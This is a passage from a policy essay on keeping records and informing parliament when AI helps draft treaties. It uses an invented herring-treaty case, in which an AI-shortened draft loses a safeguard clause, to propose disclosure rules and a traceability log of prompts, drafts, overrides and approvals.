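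Parliaments can still ask for facts that do not reveal the mandate. In Britain, the government normally lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratification, with an explanatory memorandum. The memorandum could state whether AI drafted any obligations, how many people reviewed the final text and which clauses of the previous agreement are missing from the new one. A list of missing clauses, unlike a general statement that "AI tools assisted officials", would have revealed the lost herring safeguard while Parliament could still object.

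For the longer term, Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard (2025), in *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism*, propose that international bodies publish agendas, non-sensitive minutes and successive drafts within 6 to 12 months after talks close. They would allow longer delays for concrete, reviewable security reasons. If a body withholds a document, it should record that the document exists and why it is secret. They also propose that translations carry notes on contested terms, and that systems that help draft texts keep their prompts, outputs and audit logs.

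That timetable suits a large climate conference better than annual talks between two neighbours. The neighbour could learn from successive herring drafts how quickly the home government concedes, and use that knowledge the following year. Bilateral drafts may need to stay closed for longer, on a fixed schedule that officials cannot extend only to avoid embarrassment. Cafiero and colleagues' rule about recording withheld documents would work immediately, because a record reveals that a draft exists without revealing its contents.

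Leaders' own use of chatbots can also leave gaps in the record. Dille (2026), in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, reports that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's AI use. If a minister asks a chatbot on a personal phone to improve a clause, the ministry's archive will contain the new wording but not the conversation behind it. Ministers should use the official system for any text that may reach another government, and if they have already used something else, they should send the archive a copy of the conversation.

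### The record to keep

Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before harm forces courts to improvise. A ministry does not need to wait for a law. The record for the herring draft could look like this (all entries are invented):

| Record | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate version | Version 4, 3 March: keep the safeguard clause | Whether the text followed the minister's instructions |
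| Model version | Supplier's February release, unchanged since testing | Whether an update caused the error |
| Prompts | Deputy head, 21:40: cut the text to thirty pages | Who asked for the change |
| Drafts | Article 11 present in draft 6, absent from draft 7 | When the clause disappeared |
| Overrides and reasons | Reviewer restored Article 4 because the system had narrowed it; no change to Article 11 | What the reviewer noticed |
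| Approver | Reviewer, 23:55, two hours after receiving draft 7 | Who approved the text, and under what conditions |

This record would change the argument between the four people. The minister had wanted the clause, and the model had not changed since testing. The deputy head had ordered the cut late at night, and the reviewer had two hours to read the result. She still missed Article 11, but an inquiry would also have to question the deputy head about the deadline and the system owner about the missing warning. If the ministry had recorded only the approver's name, the blame would have shifted towards her.

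*Law at the Speed of AI* recommends recording the responsible person and the scope of the system's authority before the system acts, which prevents people from rewriting their duties after an error. The ministry should store copies where neither the system nor the supplier can alter them, and keep them for at least as long as the treaty is in force. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows judges to consult a treaty's preparatory work to confirm its meaning or resolve an ambiguity, so the drafts the two governments exchanged could matter decades later.

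If the ministry keeps every prompt, officials who expect to see theirs in a newspaper may stop asking candid questions, or ask them on a private account. Keeping the prompts secret for a fixed period would reassure these officials, but auditors and a parliamentary committee should be able to inspect the prompts sooner. The ministry also has to keep every draft as the system wrote it, because the supplier may have retired the model by the time anyone investigates, and even the same model may produce a different text from the same prompt.
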